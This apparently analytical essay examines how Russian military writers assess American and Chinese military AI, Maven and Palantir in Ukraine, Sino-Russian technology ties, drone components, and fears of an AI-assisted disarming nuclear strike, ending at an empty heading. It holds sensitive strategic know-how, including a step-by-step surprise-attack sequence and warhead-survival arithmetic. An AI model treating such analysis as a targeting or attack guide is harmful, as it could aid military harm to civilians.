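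### What a coefficient of five to fifteen does

Soviet and Russian planners convert such differences in quality into numbers when they calculate the correlation of forces. In the simplest version, they multiply the number of units of each type by a coefficient for quality and compare each side's total. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Russian authors treat AI as a disproportionate factor in this calculation, and a 2021 article by Zarudnitsky and a 2023 article by Ermolin, Zubov and Fomin estimate that AI might make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective.

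In a hypothetical case, the Americans and the Russians each have 100 artillery batteries. AI targeting software is installed in 20 of the American batteries and 10 of the Russian ones. If an ordinary battery counts as 1 and a battery with AI counts as *k*, the American total is 80 + 20*k* and the Russian total is 90 + 10*k*.

| Value of *k* | American total | Russian total | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
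| 1.2 | 104 | 102 | 2% |
| 5 | 180 | 140 | 29% |
| 15 | 380 | 240 | 58% |

The number of batteries is the same in every row. If AI improves a battery by a fifth, the Russian lag has little effect. If the coefficient *k* is 15, Russia would need another 140 ordinary batteries to catch up, which is more than it has. As *k* rises further, the ratio approaches two to one, and the ordinary batteries that make up most of both forces have little effect on it.

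A delay has an even larger effect. Suppose both armies intend to convert all 100 batteries, but the Americans finish two years before the Russians start. For those two years, the American advantage equals the coefficient, so it is 1.2 to 1, 5 to 1 or 15 to 1. Military planners often use the rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. With either of the two higher coefficients, the Americans would exceed that ratio, and a two-year delay in installing software would look like a period in which Russia could lose a war.

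The same arithmetic is also a good argument for funding military AI. In the first example, with a coefficient of 15, Russia could close the gap by converting ten more batteries instead of raising 140 new ones. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian writers describe AI both as a critical threat and as a relatively cheap way to neutralise a stronger opponent.

The evidence for the estimate is thin. Puranen and Kukkola report no test, battle or calculation to support it. Its upper end is three times its lower end. It also covers weapons in general, although software that helps a drone recognise a tank may do little for a submarine. In 2021 there was very little combat from which anyone could have measured such an effect.

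Even a correct figure for a weapon could mislead a planner who applied it to a whole force. A battery that receives 40 shells a day and needs ten to destroy a target can destroy four targets a day. If AI corrects its aim so that it needs only two shells per target, it can destroy 20, a fivefold improvement on a test range. But if reconnaissance finds only six targets a day, the battery can destroy only six, an improvement of 50 per cent. The enemy will also respond with decoys and jamming, which could reduce the gain further. A planner who used the test-range coefficient would count the battery as five batteries without AI, when its effect in battle was closer to that of one and a half.

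### American AI in Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran

The war in Ukraine let Russian writers observe American-made AI in use. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in Its Military Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, cites a January 2025 account from the Russian news site Vzglyad. According to Vzglyad, Maven and the American data company Palantir helped Ukraine collect, decode and translate Russian military communications and then strike Russian targets. Vzglyad concluded that the United States was using the war to test its military AI against Russians.

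Western research supports part of this. Konaev (2023), in *Tomorrow's Technology in Today's War*, found that American and allied forces outside Ukraine had developed and run most of the advanced systems for combining data and guiding strikes. Private companies supplied technology and know-how, and in return gained battlefield data to refine their products. But Konaev found it hard to tell how widely anyone was using AI in the war, or with what effect. Companies can also learn from a war even if their government did not back one side in order to test technology. The Russian business outlet BFM.ru, in *Украина стала одним из полигонов для обкатки системы Maven* (2026), called Ukraine a proving ground for Maven, but quoted the military expert Dmitry Kornev as saying that Ukraine, too, was using Palantir to try out new software in combat.

 

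By 2026 Maven had grown from a tool for searching drone video into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and assigning targets. Yuri Knutov, a historian of the air defence forces, told RT in September 2026 that Palantir had introduced the system into Ukrainian command on several parts of the front. A month earlier, in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Пентагон использует систему ИИ Palantir* (2026), he wrote that it takes in data from mobile phones, reconnaissance groups, aircraft and satellites "like a vacuum cleaner", ranks the threats and divides the targets among the available weapons. He added that even old Soviet guns can then hit a target after very few ranging shots.

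Knutov also lists the system's weaknesses. It makes errors that its developers cannot always explain, and its early, centralised design meant that losing the main server could paralyse it. Palantir has since spread the computing across shipping containers, so that if an enemy destroys one, others take over. He thinks a similar Ukrainian network for air defence worked well against low-flying targets until Russia began using large numbers of long-range loitering munitions (drones that circle before they strike). This analysis is more useful than a general coefficient because it describes a particular system and how an opponent might defeat it.

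He is much briefer about the American operations. He writes that the United States had already used Maven in Venezuela and was using it in Iran, but he does not try to show what it contributed in either place. American forces also have satellites, stealth aircraft and long experience of joint operations, so a successful operation is weak evidence about AI unless the software's effect can be separated from theirs.

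In July 2026 RT relayed to Russian readers a London *Times* report that Maven would help NATO track possible Russian troop movements near Russia's western frontier. NATO members can reasonably call this early warning of an attack, but a Russian planner may notice that the same data would help NATO choose targets.

### The Pentagon's plans, seen from Moscow

Kozyulin's slides of April 2026 give the fullest of these recent Russian accounts of American policy. He reports that the Pentagon has made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the defence budget, and that the Pentagon's 2026 strategy prioritises an "Agent Network" for experiments with AI agents in battle management. Such agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks without constant human supervision. He also notes that the US Army swore in four technology executives, from companies such as Palantir, Meta and OpenAI,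 as reserve lieutenant colonels in June 2025.

His main evidence for a new arms race is American military spending. By his figures, the total budget grew by 26 per cent between 2010 and 2024, while spending on research and development grew by 129 per cent, from $63.3 billion to $145 billion. These figures appear to ignore inflation. American consumer prices rose by a little over 40 per cent in those years, so in real terms research spending grew by closer to 60 per cent and the total budget shrank. The research money also pays for aircraft, missiles and ships as well as AI. Spending has still shifted towards future weapons, but by less than the slides suggest.

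Other numbers in the slides should also be read with caution. Kozyulin gives Maven a multi-year budget of $13 billion on one slide and lists $1.3 billion for Palantir's work on it on another. He does not explain how the two figures relate. A table based on reports to the United Nations puts American military research spending at about €60 billion in 2015 and Russia's at €10 million in 2016. Russia certainly spent far more than that, so the table reflects what Moscow chose to report and is a poor measure of the gap between the two countries.

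Russian experts disagree about whether that gap can be closed. Vladimir Prikhvatilov of the Academy of Military Sciences said in January 2024 that Russia had "virtually no chances to catch up" with the Chinese or the Americans for now, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor. Knutov called the lag temporary in August 2026, but his forecast depends on a Russian satellite network that is not due to start reaching orbit until next year. In October, Kozyulin predicted that Russia would create its own equivalent of Maven, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания российского аналога систем Palantir оценили* (2026).

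The most senior recent comment came from Dmitry Shcherbinin, a deputy defence minister. In RIA Novosti's *В Минобороны оценили заявления американской Palantir о применении ИИ в боях* (2026), published on 24 November, he accepts that AI is already a key factor in gaining a military advantage. But he says that statements by Palantir and Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, contain a good deal of marketing, and that some of the companies' products are only prospects so far. As a Russian official, he has an obvious reason to play down American technology that his own forces face in Ukraine. He may still be right about the marketing, and a planner who agreed with him would choose a coefficient well below five.

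## How Russian military writers read Chinese AI

Russian officials openly call China a leader in AI and praise it as a supplier and partner. They seldom discuss in public whether it could become a danger, although the two countries share a border of more than 4,000 kilometres and China's economy is far larger.

At the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026, Sber head German Gref said Russia was six to eight months behind China in AI but that this was not critical, according to RIA Novosti. His bank builds the GigaChat models, so he had reason to play down the gap. A lag measured in months also reveals little about computing power. A Russian model may match a Chinese one from the previous winter on a test while its developers lack the chips to train the next version or serve millions of users. Bendett's 2024 CNAS report was more pessimistic, predicting that Russia would trail both China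 and the United States in the near to medium term.

China may have prompted the best-known Russian statement about AI. Puranen and Kukkola cite the researcher Julien Nocetti, who argued that Putin was responding to China's first national AI plan when he made his 2017 remark about ruling the world. The plan had appeared that summer and aimed at world leadership in AI by 2030. The timing is consistent with Nocetti's argument but doesn't prove it.

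### Why Burenok says nothing about Chinese programmes

Burenok's April 2021 article names China as a leader of the technological race but, as Fink observes, says nothing about its programmes.

He may have had too little information about China. The Pentagon publishes budgets and testimony in English, whereas China, according to Puranen and Kukkola, has still not published a strategy devoted to military AI. But China's 2017 plan and 2019 defence white paper were public, and academics at Moscow's RUDN University found enough material to write an article comparing the American and Chinese experience.

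Tact is another possible reason, since *Military Thought* belongs to the General Staff and criticizing a partner's army could cause embarrassment. But tact doesn't explain why he didn't praise Chinese work either. More likely, he wrote about the army that Russian officers expect to fight. All three reasons may have played a part, and one article is not enough to show how much each mattered.

Puranen and Kukkola found the same pattern in a larger sample, a decade of Russian writing on military AI. They identified seven shared beliefs, none of them about China, and concluded that the United States is the reference point for Russian thinking.

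### Puranen and Kukkola's comparison

Puranen and Kukkola's article, published in December 2025, compares Russian and Chinese texts from January 2014 to October 2024. The Russian texts come mainly from a commercial database of military and security periodicals, plus some foreign policy journals. The Chinese texts include books, academic articles and the army's newspaper. Puranen and Kukkola marked the references to AI, sorted them into themes, and condensed the themes into "core assumptions", the shared ideas about war on which the rest of a country's military thinking depends.

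This method can show which ideas recur, but not how common they are. The article does not report the number of texts or whether the two researchers coded them independently. It also cites a 2001 book, from well outside the study period, for the Russian claim that AI will shorten wars.

The paper lists seven Russian and six Chinese assumptions. It numbers all of them except the sixth Chinese one, an "overarching" assumption about military power. Four of the Russian assumptions cover roughly the same subjects as four of the Chinese ones.

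| Subject | Russian authors | Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI helps commanders decide quickly on incomplete information | AI links sensors and weapons, and people and machines plan together |
| Robots | Robots reduce casualties and replace costly platforms and specialists | Unmanned, and later autonomous, weapons do the fighting |
| Information | Information superiority decides success in peace and war | The contest shifts to "supremacy of intelligence" |
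| Military power | AI brings a revolutionary change in quality | AI transforms the nature of military power |
| Asymmetry | A small investment in AI can neutralise a stronger opponent | – |
| Deterrence | AI affects strategic stability | – |
| Sovereignty | A great power must control its own information technology | – |
| Organisation | – | Big platforms and fixed units give way to changing groups of people and machines |
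| Hybrid war | – | War includes economic, cyber and psychological pressure |

A dash means only that Puranen and Kukkola found no separate assumption on the subject. For example, Russian authors also discuss hybrid war. Chinese authors also expect autonomous weapons to be cheap, because a drone needs no pressurised cockpit and its maker can copy the software instead of training another pilot.

Chinese and Russian writers differ most in whether they see AI mainly as an opportunity or a threat. Many Chinese scholars see it as a chance to "leap" from behind into the lead. They believe that if China moves first, it could challenge American dominance even if it converts only a small part of its forces. Russian authors see an opportunity too, but Puranen and Kukkola find that they treat AI more as a threat. Two of the assumptions found only in the Russian literature concern things Russia could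 lose: its nuclear deterrent and its standing as a great power.

Military writers can draw opposite forecasts from the same technology. Pang Hongliang of China's National Defence University wrote in 2018 that robotic forces would make escalation easier to manage, and imagined great powers fighting limited wars at sea or in deserts, far from cities. Russian authors worry that AI will help an enemy disarm a nuclear power or kill its leaders, which would make such a war much harder to keep limited.

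Puranen and Kukkola tentatively suggest that China's position as a rising power explains its optimism. Their sources may also exaggerate the contrast with Russia. In China, the army and the Communist Party define the current "form of warfare" and have announced the next one, so an author who predicts a great transformation is following an official forecast. Russian terms are more contested. Books, which make up part of the Chinese sample, also have more room than journal articles to discuss the distant future. A 2021 Chinese book describes a future in which artificial general intelligence commands whole formations.

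Russian and Chinese writers both measure their own militaries against American command networks such as CJADC2. Puranen and Kukkola think that a change in American views would probably change Russian and Chinese views too. Chinese writers hope to leap ahead, but they also have some fear, because they admit that China is behind.

### Supremacy of intelligence

Chinese theorists call the coming form of war "intelligentised" warfare, meaning war in which AI has the central role. Russian writers use a similar term, "intellectualization", but apply it mainly to command systems and weapons, and less often to war as a whole. In Chinese theory, armies fight for a different kind of supremacy in each form of war. In mechanised war, they fought for supremacy in firepower and manoeuvre. In today's "informatised" war, which depends on sensors, networks and precision weapons, they fight for supremacy in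 information. In intelligentised war, they will fight for supremacy in intelligence, meaning thinking rather than spying.

If two headquarters, A and B, are looking for the same tank column, and A finds it in two minutes while B needs ten, A has information superiority. A has supremacy of intelligence if both receive the same drone picture at the same moment but A acts on it faster. A's software proposes several plans and its commander picks one within five minutes, while B's staff take 20. A can act four times in the time B takes to act once, so B's order will be out of date by the time it is given. A can slow B further with false reports that make its officers hesitate.

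According to Puranen and Kukkola, Chinese authors expect this advantage to come from better algorithms, more and better data, and disturbing how people in the opponent's command system think. The main targets are senior decision-makers, although some authors extend the idea to an entire population.

Like Chinese authors, Russian authors count faster decisions and manipulation of the opponent as part of information superiority. But they tend to see it as something to win before a war or in its opening phase, so that aircraft and then ground troops can operate freely. They also fit AI into existing theories of information warfare, whereas Chinese authors expect a revolution. In Russian writing, a commander would use AI as an assistant. Chinese authors write of "hybrid intelligence", in which people and machines think through an operation together. They expect this to change how armies are organised,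 which Russian authors hardly discuss.

Puranen and Kukkola find no shared "Eurasian" way of thinking about war so far. They think one could develop through exercises and joint research, probably with Chinese ideas dominant, although Russian traditionalism and great-power pride stand in the way. It would most likely be based on the belief, which both sides share, that superior information and thinking win wars.

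### Agreements, and what came of them

Russian and Chinese officials have promised joint work on high technology for more than a decade. Edmonds and colleagues, writing in May 2021, trace the current partnership to agreements that Xi Jinping signed in Moscow in May 2015. The two governments then set up an innovation park, annual meetings for companies and technology competitions. In September 2019 they added an investment fund with an initial budget of $1 billion and a focus on AI research. They declared 2020 and 2021 years of scientific cooperation, but the pandemic shifted most of that effort to medicine.

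The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei did much of China's commercial AI work in Russia. It opened research institutes in Moscow and St Petersburg in 2017, and in 2019 it bought the Russian start-up Vocord's facial recognition technology and hired most of its staff. By 2020 it had ten joint laboratories with Russian universities and institutes. It also planned to build a Russian AI network of 20 universities, more than 100 software companies and over 100,000 developers by 2025.

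Huawei spent $392 million with Russian suppliers in the three years to the end of 2019 and planned to spend $800 million in the six years to the end of 2025. Its average annual spending would therefore have risen only from about $131 million to $133 million. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that foreign partnerships had played a fairly small part in Russian AI, except for those with Huawei and the South Korean company Samsung. Russia was a small market and offered foreign companies few special advantages.

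Much of the benefit also went to China. Russian universities received money and access to a global company, and Huawei gained Russian mathematicians and programmers. Most of the projects Edmonds and colleagues list are civilian, including cameras, rail transport and a router for gamers, though an army can also use software that recognises faces and objects.

Official meetings continue, and a Russian-Chinese expert council on AI held its first meeting in Irkutsk on 19 and 20 September 2026. Both governments sent officials. The Siberian news agency SIA describes the council as the key working body for synchronising the two countries' "technology stacks", the layers of chips, software and standards on which AI runs. Eleven years after the Moscow agreements, Andrei Neznamov of Sber, which had proposed the council, expressed the modest hope that it would allow a move "from discussions to real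 joint projects".

### Chips and models after the sanctions

Western export controls made China more important to Russia, but China did not have to supply what Russia most wanted. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Russia makes no advanced chips of its own and trains its models on supercomputers that were built before the full-scale war and use older Nvidia processors. Gref went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the best Chinese chips. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive.

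The report gives no reason. China may want the chips for its own companies, or Chinese manufacturers may fear American penalties. China shares Russia's hostility to American controls but, as far as is known, has not yet agreed to help Russia make up for them. Russia is looking for other ways to get computing power. A new decree lets its companies use data centres abroad if the security services approve. Putin signed it after Ukrainian drones targeted data centres and supercomputers in Russia.

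Chinese models are much easier to obtain. Sputnik's Chinese-language service reported on 1 December 2026 that the Valdai Club, a Moscow discussion forum with close ties to the Kremlin, had found growing interest among Russian companies in Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. The developers of these models publish their weights, or trained parameters, so a Russian company can download a model, adapt it and run it on its own computers. This saves most of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch. The club also said that Russians could learn from China's experience of running AI on a mixture of chips.

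Open weights also partly address Putin's worry about a foreigner pressing a button, because nobody in China can switch off a copy already running in Moscow. But a Chinese company can stop publishing new versions, and then the Russian copy will gradually fall behind. Open weights also do not rule out hidden behaviour, because neural networks are hard to interpret.

Russian executives nevertheless present the relationship with China as a form of independence. Nezavisimaya Gazeta reported in July 2026 that Alexander Vedyakhin of Sber told a conference in China that Russia and China shared the task of securing technological sovereignty in AI.

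Russia is still developing its own models. Sber presented GigaChat 4 in Moscow in November. Chugueva (2026) reports in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* that it can take in 2,000 to 2,500 pages of text at once. This is useful, but it doesn't show how well the model reasons about what it has read, or whether Sber has enough chips to keep up with the next Chinese release.

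### Chinese and American parts in Russian weapons

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that reportedly uses AI to select its own targets. *China-Russia-Ukraine* (Ratzan, 2025), a survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists its Chinese parts: a Leetop A203 minicomputer, motors, control mechanisms, data storage and range finders. The drone also contained American and Japanese components. The A203 is a board designed to carry one of Nvidia's small Jetson processors, so the Chinese computer depends on an American design.

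Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Russia also uses Nvidia's civilian Jetson Orin modules in several types of strike weapon with machine vision. These modules process camera images on board, so a drone can follow a target after jamming has cut its link to the operator.

Estimates of Russia's dependence on China vary with what people count. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, puts the Chinese share of electronics found in Russian drones at 80 per cent by early 2025. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia's new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology*, reports that 52 of the 93 foreign parts identified in the Geran-5, a small jet-powered weapon, were American. The first figure covers many kinds of drone, while the second covers only one model. A count by brand also lists an American chip as American even if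 a Chinese trader sold it to Russia. Both figures come from the Ukrainian side, which wants other governments to tighten export controls, but investigators can check the markings on recovered parts.

The trade is easier to document. The Geran-5 carries a Chinese modem for a mesh network, in which drones relay each other's signals so that an operator can reach aircraft far beyond the range of his own transmitter. Vivdych (2026), in *A modem from a Russian drone led reporters to its Chinese maker*, describes how journalists posing as a Russian military supplier asked the manufacturer for 500 modems. The company sent an invoice for $2.87 million, or about $5,700 per modem, and did not object to the military use. This shows that one company was willing to make the sale, but not that the Chinese government had approved it.

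China gets military help in return. According to *New report tracks how Russia helps China build better drones* (Yurchenko, 2026), Russian designs for rocket-launched drones probably influenced weapons that China unveiled in 2025, and Russian wind tunnels kept testing aircraft models for China's largest arms maker after the invasion of Ukraine. An unnamed source in Ukrainian military intelligence also said that Russia planned to train about 600 Chinese military personnel in 2025, partly in how to counter Western weapons. This claim comes only from that source, who is not impartial.

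### The FSB's suspicion of China

In May 2021 Edmonds and colleagues saw "no signs" that Russia and China were drifting apart over technology. Nine months later, three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) approved Entente-4, a counterintelligence programme against Chinese spying. The programme became public in June 2025, when the *New York Times* reported on an internal FSB document that refers to China as "the enemy".

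The eight-page document accuses Chinese intelligence of recruiting Russian officials, scientists and businesspeople. According to Euromaidan Press, it says Chinese agents were especially interested in Russian drone tactics, methods of modernising equipment and ways to counter Western weapons. It tells FSB officers to monitor the Chinese messaging app WeChat and hack the phones of suspected spies. It also raises concerns about Chinese activity in the Arctic and Central Asia, and about Chinese scholars looking for traces of "ancient Chinese peoples" in the Russian Far East.

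The document's origin is uncertain. Judah and Sonne (2025), in *How The Times Obtained Secret Russian Intelligence Documents*, say a cybercrime group advertised it online as part of a collection. International Intrigue's *China Spying on Russia?* asks whether the group got it through a hack, from an unhappy Russian or from Western spies. Six Western intelligence agencies judged it authentic, but their governments would welcome a quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. The document is undated, and RBC-Ukraine notes it may be a draft from late 2023 or early 2024.

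Komersant Ukrainian's *NYT* (2025) summarises a second *Times* report, in which cybersecurity experts describe Chinese hackers attacking Russian government agencies and defence companies, especially since May 2022. This separate evidence suggests that the FSB's concerns had some basis.

This is fairly good evidence that Russian counterintelligence officers distrust China. It is much weaker evidence that the rest of the Russian state does, because counterintelligence officers are expected to suspect friends as well as enemies. None of these accounts mentions Chinese AI as a military threat. The closest they come is the fear that China will learn from Russia's experience with drones.

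The document helps explain why such fears rarely appear in print. It bars officers from publicly naming Chinese intelligence as a potential enemy and requires approval from senior officials before any sensitive step. It came too late to explain Burenok's silence in 2021, but military authors may well have followed a similar unwritten rule. If so, leaving China out of their articles doesn't show that they trust it.

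Rules on technology are a better guide, because officials have to write them down. A government that feared hidden functions in Chinese AI would probably keep it out of power stations and banks. The Russian law of July 2026 is only partly cautious, since the government plans to use "national" models in critical infrastructure even though they have open-source components.

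## Fear of a disarming surprise attack

Russian officials keep most of their worries about China private, but they often speak publicly about an American surprise attack. They fear a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy so much of an opponent's nuclear force that the attacker could bear the retaliation. A government that expects such a strike has good reason to keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes, which makes a false warning far more dangerous.

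### The attack that Russian strategists imagine

Alexander Velez-Green's *The Unsettling View From Moscow* (CNAS, 2017) examines articles by Russian military strategists, many of them from *Military Thought*. The strategists expected a major war to reach the whole country at once, and so quickly that a state that lost the initiative at the start might never regain it. They worried that cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons, fast conventional missiles and some autonomous weapons might one day threaten Russia's nuclear forces.

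Put in order, these threats make up a single attack. It would begin with hackers trying to cut the lines that carry orders to the missile forces and other weapons blinding the satellites that watch for launches. At almost the same moment, precision missiles would hit command posts and the leaders inside them, which strategists call a decapitation attack. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) describes one possible method, sending a few warheads through part of an orbit so that they arrive with very little warning. The attack would have few leaders to target, because analysts believe that only Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have the briefcases that can authorise a nuclear launch, and one of the other two must countersign Putin's order (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026).

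More missiles would then hit silos, bombers on their airfields, submarines in port and the garrisons of truck-mounted missiles. American reconnaissance would have to find any trucks that had already left. With its communications damaged, Russia would fire its surviving missiles, probably in small, uncoordinated groups, and American missile defences would try to shoot them down.

The Pentagon runs these programmes separately and has other reasons for most of them, but a Russian planner considers them together because each one would make the next step of a surprise attack easier.

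### From the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

Missile defence is the last step in this sequence, and it explains why Russian officials still complain about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which ended in 2002. The 1972 treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only two small areas each, which they soon reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors. If a country could not protect its cities, it could not hope to strike first and escape retaliation, and its rival did not need extra missiles to overcome its defences.

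President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. He wanted a missile defence against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Putin called the decision a mistake but said at the time that it did not threaten Russia's security. But in 2018 he announced a series of new nuclear weapons as a direct response to the withdrawal, according to *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026).

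American policy has since moved closer to what Moscow said it feared. In January 2025 Trump ordered the development of a missile defence, now called Golden Dome, against attacks by any adversary. Lamb and Grego describe a system with weapons on land, at sea and in space, and list Russian missiles among those it should stop. The order also calls for ways to defeat an adversary's missiles before launch. To a Russian planner, it therefore combines the first and last steps of a disarming strike, destroying missiles before launch and intercepting any that survive, though American officials may see the pre-launch part as one more layer of defence.

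Russian officials have made this argument repeatedly in 2026. In August RIA Novosti quoted Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative in Geneva, as saying that Golden Dome includes offensive capabilities despite its declared purpose. In October Konstantin Vorontsov of the Foreign Ministry told the UN General Assembly that the United States would soon put weapons in space so that it could use force "in space, from space or against space", according to Vesti. The military analyst Konstantin Sivkov was blunter in June, saying that the system is meant to neutralise Russian strategic missiles, according to Lenta.ru. He is right that Russian missiles are among its targets. It is unclear whether the system can stop many of them, but the spending is large enough to make people in Moscow wonder. Moskva 24 (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the cost at $185 billion and reported a new phase of interceptor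 tests.

### How many warheads would survive

Russian planners care about a few percentage points because few warheads might survive an attack and get past missile defences. Suppose Russia has 1,500 warheads ready for use, close to the 1,549 it declared in September 2022, its last published figure. An attack that destroys 90 per cent of them leaves 150. If missile defences then intercept 30 per cent of the remainder, 105 get through.

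| Destroyed in the first strike | Warheads left | After 30% interception |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 105 |
| 97% | 45 | about 31 |

Raising the success rate of the first strike by seven percentage points cuts the retaliation by 70 per cent. When the success rate is already high, a modest improvement in finding missiles therefore reduces retaliation more than a large improvement in shooting them down.

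It is hard to imagine an American president finding even 31 nuclear explosions bearable, so both rows still describe a deterrent in the ordinary sense. But Russian planners cannot be sure that every future president will agree, or that a president who already expects a Russian attack would not rather face 31 warheads than 1,500.

Russia could also add warheads. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but the United States refused, and an American official called the treaty a "bad deal". Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia has indicated it will stay within the limits anyway. They estimate that it could deploy up to 60 per cent more warheads on the missiles and bombers it already has. In the example, Russia would then start with 2,400 warheads and have about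 50 left after the worse of the two attacks. Loading the extra warheads would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and perhaps several years for all the land-based missiles, so Russia would have to start before a crisis began.

### Why mobile missiles matter most

AI adds little to an attack on silos, because they do not move and satellites photographed them long ago. Submarines are hard to find because sea water blocks radar and light. AI could matter more against road-mobile missiles, which survive by hiding among forests, sheds and ordinary lorries. An attacker may already have a picture of one without having noticed it, and software that searches pictures quickly could take away much of that protection.

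Press reports gave Russian planners evidence of the Pentagon's interest. In *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program*, Stewart (2018) reported for Reuters that the American military was testing an early system for tracking mobile launchers. It searched for patterns and anomalies in satellite images and other data, including radar that works through storms and foliage. A pilot project covered North Korea, and budget documents showed plans to extend the launcher programme to other opponents, including Russia and China. The Trump administration wanted to more than triple the budget of one such programme, to $83 million, which is small by Pentagon standards. Stewart's sources hoped that parts of the work would be usable in the early 2020s. The results are secret, but the growth of Maven since then suggests that the software has improved considerably.

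Attackers must find a launcher, still know where it is when a weapon arrives, and destroy it with that weapon. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the attack destroys about 73 per cent of the launchers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Destroying 97 per cent requires each step to succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

The second step may be the hardest. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 100 minutes to cover 1,500 kilometres, and in that time a truck-mounted launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel more than 60. The attacker would have to watch each launcher throughout the flight and send corrections to the missile aimed at it. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) accept that machine learning could help to find and track mobile missiles but caution that a disarming strike needs the information in real time.

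False sightings are another obstacle. Stewart reported that an American intelligence agency had used AI to scan 12 million images in a year. If software mistook one image in a thousand for a missile launcher, a search that size would produce 12,000 false leads. Russia can add to them with decoys. It has also given Peresvet lasers to at least five mobile missile divisions to cover their movements. Kristensen and colleagues think the lasers may be meant to blind spy satellites.

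Some of Russia's weaknesses come from how it houses and deploys its mobile missiles, not from American software. Satellite pictures show that several missile garrisons are too small for their new vehicles, and whole brigades have had to park on temporary concrete in the open. Mobile missiles are hard to find only after they leave their bases, and Russia might hesitate to send them out in a crisis because the Americans could mistake the move for preparation to attack.

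### How realistic is 97 per cent?

In 2013 Dmitry Rogozin, then the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for the arms industry, cited expert estimates that American precision weapons could destroy 80 to 90 per cent of Russia's nuclear potential.

A disarming strike on Russia looks very difficult. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia deploys about 1,796 strategic warheads: 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarine missiles and 200 at bomber bases. If a quarter of the submarine warheads are at sea and the Americans fail to find those boats, 176 warheads, almost 10 per cent of the total, would survive an attack that destroyed every silo, truck, bomber and submarine in port. To destroy 97 per cent of the warheads, the attackers would also have to sink most of the submarines at sea before those submarines could fire.

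The land-based force has about 324 missiles. Aiming two weapons at each would require 648 precise hits across a very large country. The hits would have to be nearly simultaneous, because any delay would give the remaining crews time to launch. Many silos can also withstand anything but a direct hit or a nearby nuclear explosion.

Intercepting 30 per cent of 150 warheads would mean stopping 45 of them. For most of the past decade the United States has had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each warhead to be reasonably sure of a hit, it could stop 11 and the other 139 would get through. If only 45 warheads survived a first strike, those 11 would be about a quarter of them. Today's defences would therefore matter only if the first strike had already destroyed nearly all of Russia's warheads.

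Even that assumes the interceptors hit real warheads. They work in the middle part of a missile's flight, in space, where no air slows a light decoy balloon more than a heavy warhead. Wright (2026) explains in *Space-based Missile Defense* that the two follow the same path, and that decades of work have not solved the problem of telling them apart.

Golden Dome is supposed to avoid this problem by hitting missiles from orbit while their engines are burning, before they release decoys. Wright calculates that this would be extremely hard. Russia's solid-fuel missiles burn for about three minutes, and engineers could reduce that to less than one. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so even a constellation of 2,000 would have only a few in reach of a given launch site at any moment. An attacker could overwhelm them by launching many missiles from one area, or shoot some down first to open a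 gap.

Wright's point about mass launches is weaker in the case Russians fear, because a few scattered survivors could not mount a mass launch. But the decoys and short engine burns would still work. The figures in the table are best understood as a Russian worst case, well beyond what the United States could achieve in 2026.

Russian planners have some reason to assume the worst case. Lamb and Grego argue that adversaries respond to what a defence might do in future as well as to what it can do now. The heavy Voevoda missile entered service in 1988 and is still in its silos. Its successor may last as long, so the planners choosing it must guess how well American software will find and track missiles in the 2050s.

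### Launch on warning

The simplest way to save missiles from a disarming strike is to launch on warning, which means firing them in retaliation after sensors detect the attack but before it lands. If Russia launched only half of its 892 land-based missile warheads in time, it would retaliate with 446, about three times as many as survive in the first row of the table.

Russia would have very little time to decide how to respond to an attack. Wright puts the flight time of a 10,000-kilometre missile at about 35 minutes, and a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. Satellites should detect the missiles' engines soon after launch, but ground radars can confirm the attack only when the warheads rise above the horizon. Officers must then assess the data and reach the president, who must decide and obtain a second signature. Crews must then receive and carry out the order. Russia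 keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes, so most of the delay would come from people.

Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 allows nuclear use if there is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles have been launched against Russia or its allies. It also allows nuclear use if aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons cross the Russian border after a mass launch, or if attacks on important sites would disrupt a nuclear response. These conditions closely match the sequence of attack that Russian strategists fear. The doctrine's drafters may also have wanted to frighten governments helping Ukraine. Kristensen and colleagues cannot tell whether the armed forces have changed their actual plans.

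Events since then suggest the threshold is higher than the text implies. Ukraine has repeatedly sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night. In June 2025 it launched drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases and destroyed some of the country's nuclear-capable bombers. Moscow did not respond with nuclear weapons. The raid showed that the fear of conventional attacks on nuclear forces has some basis, although bombers parked in the open are much easier targets than missiles in silos or forests.

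### AI in radars and missile units

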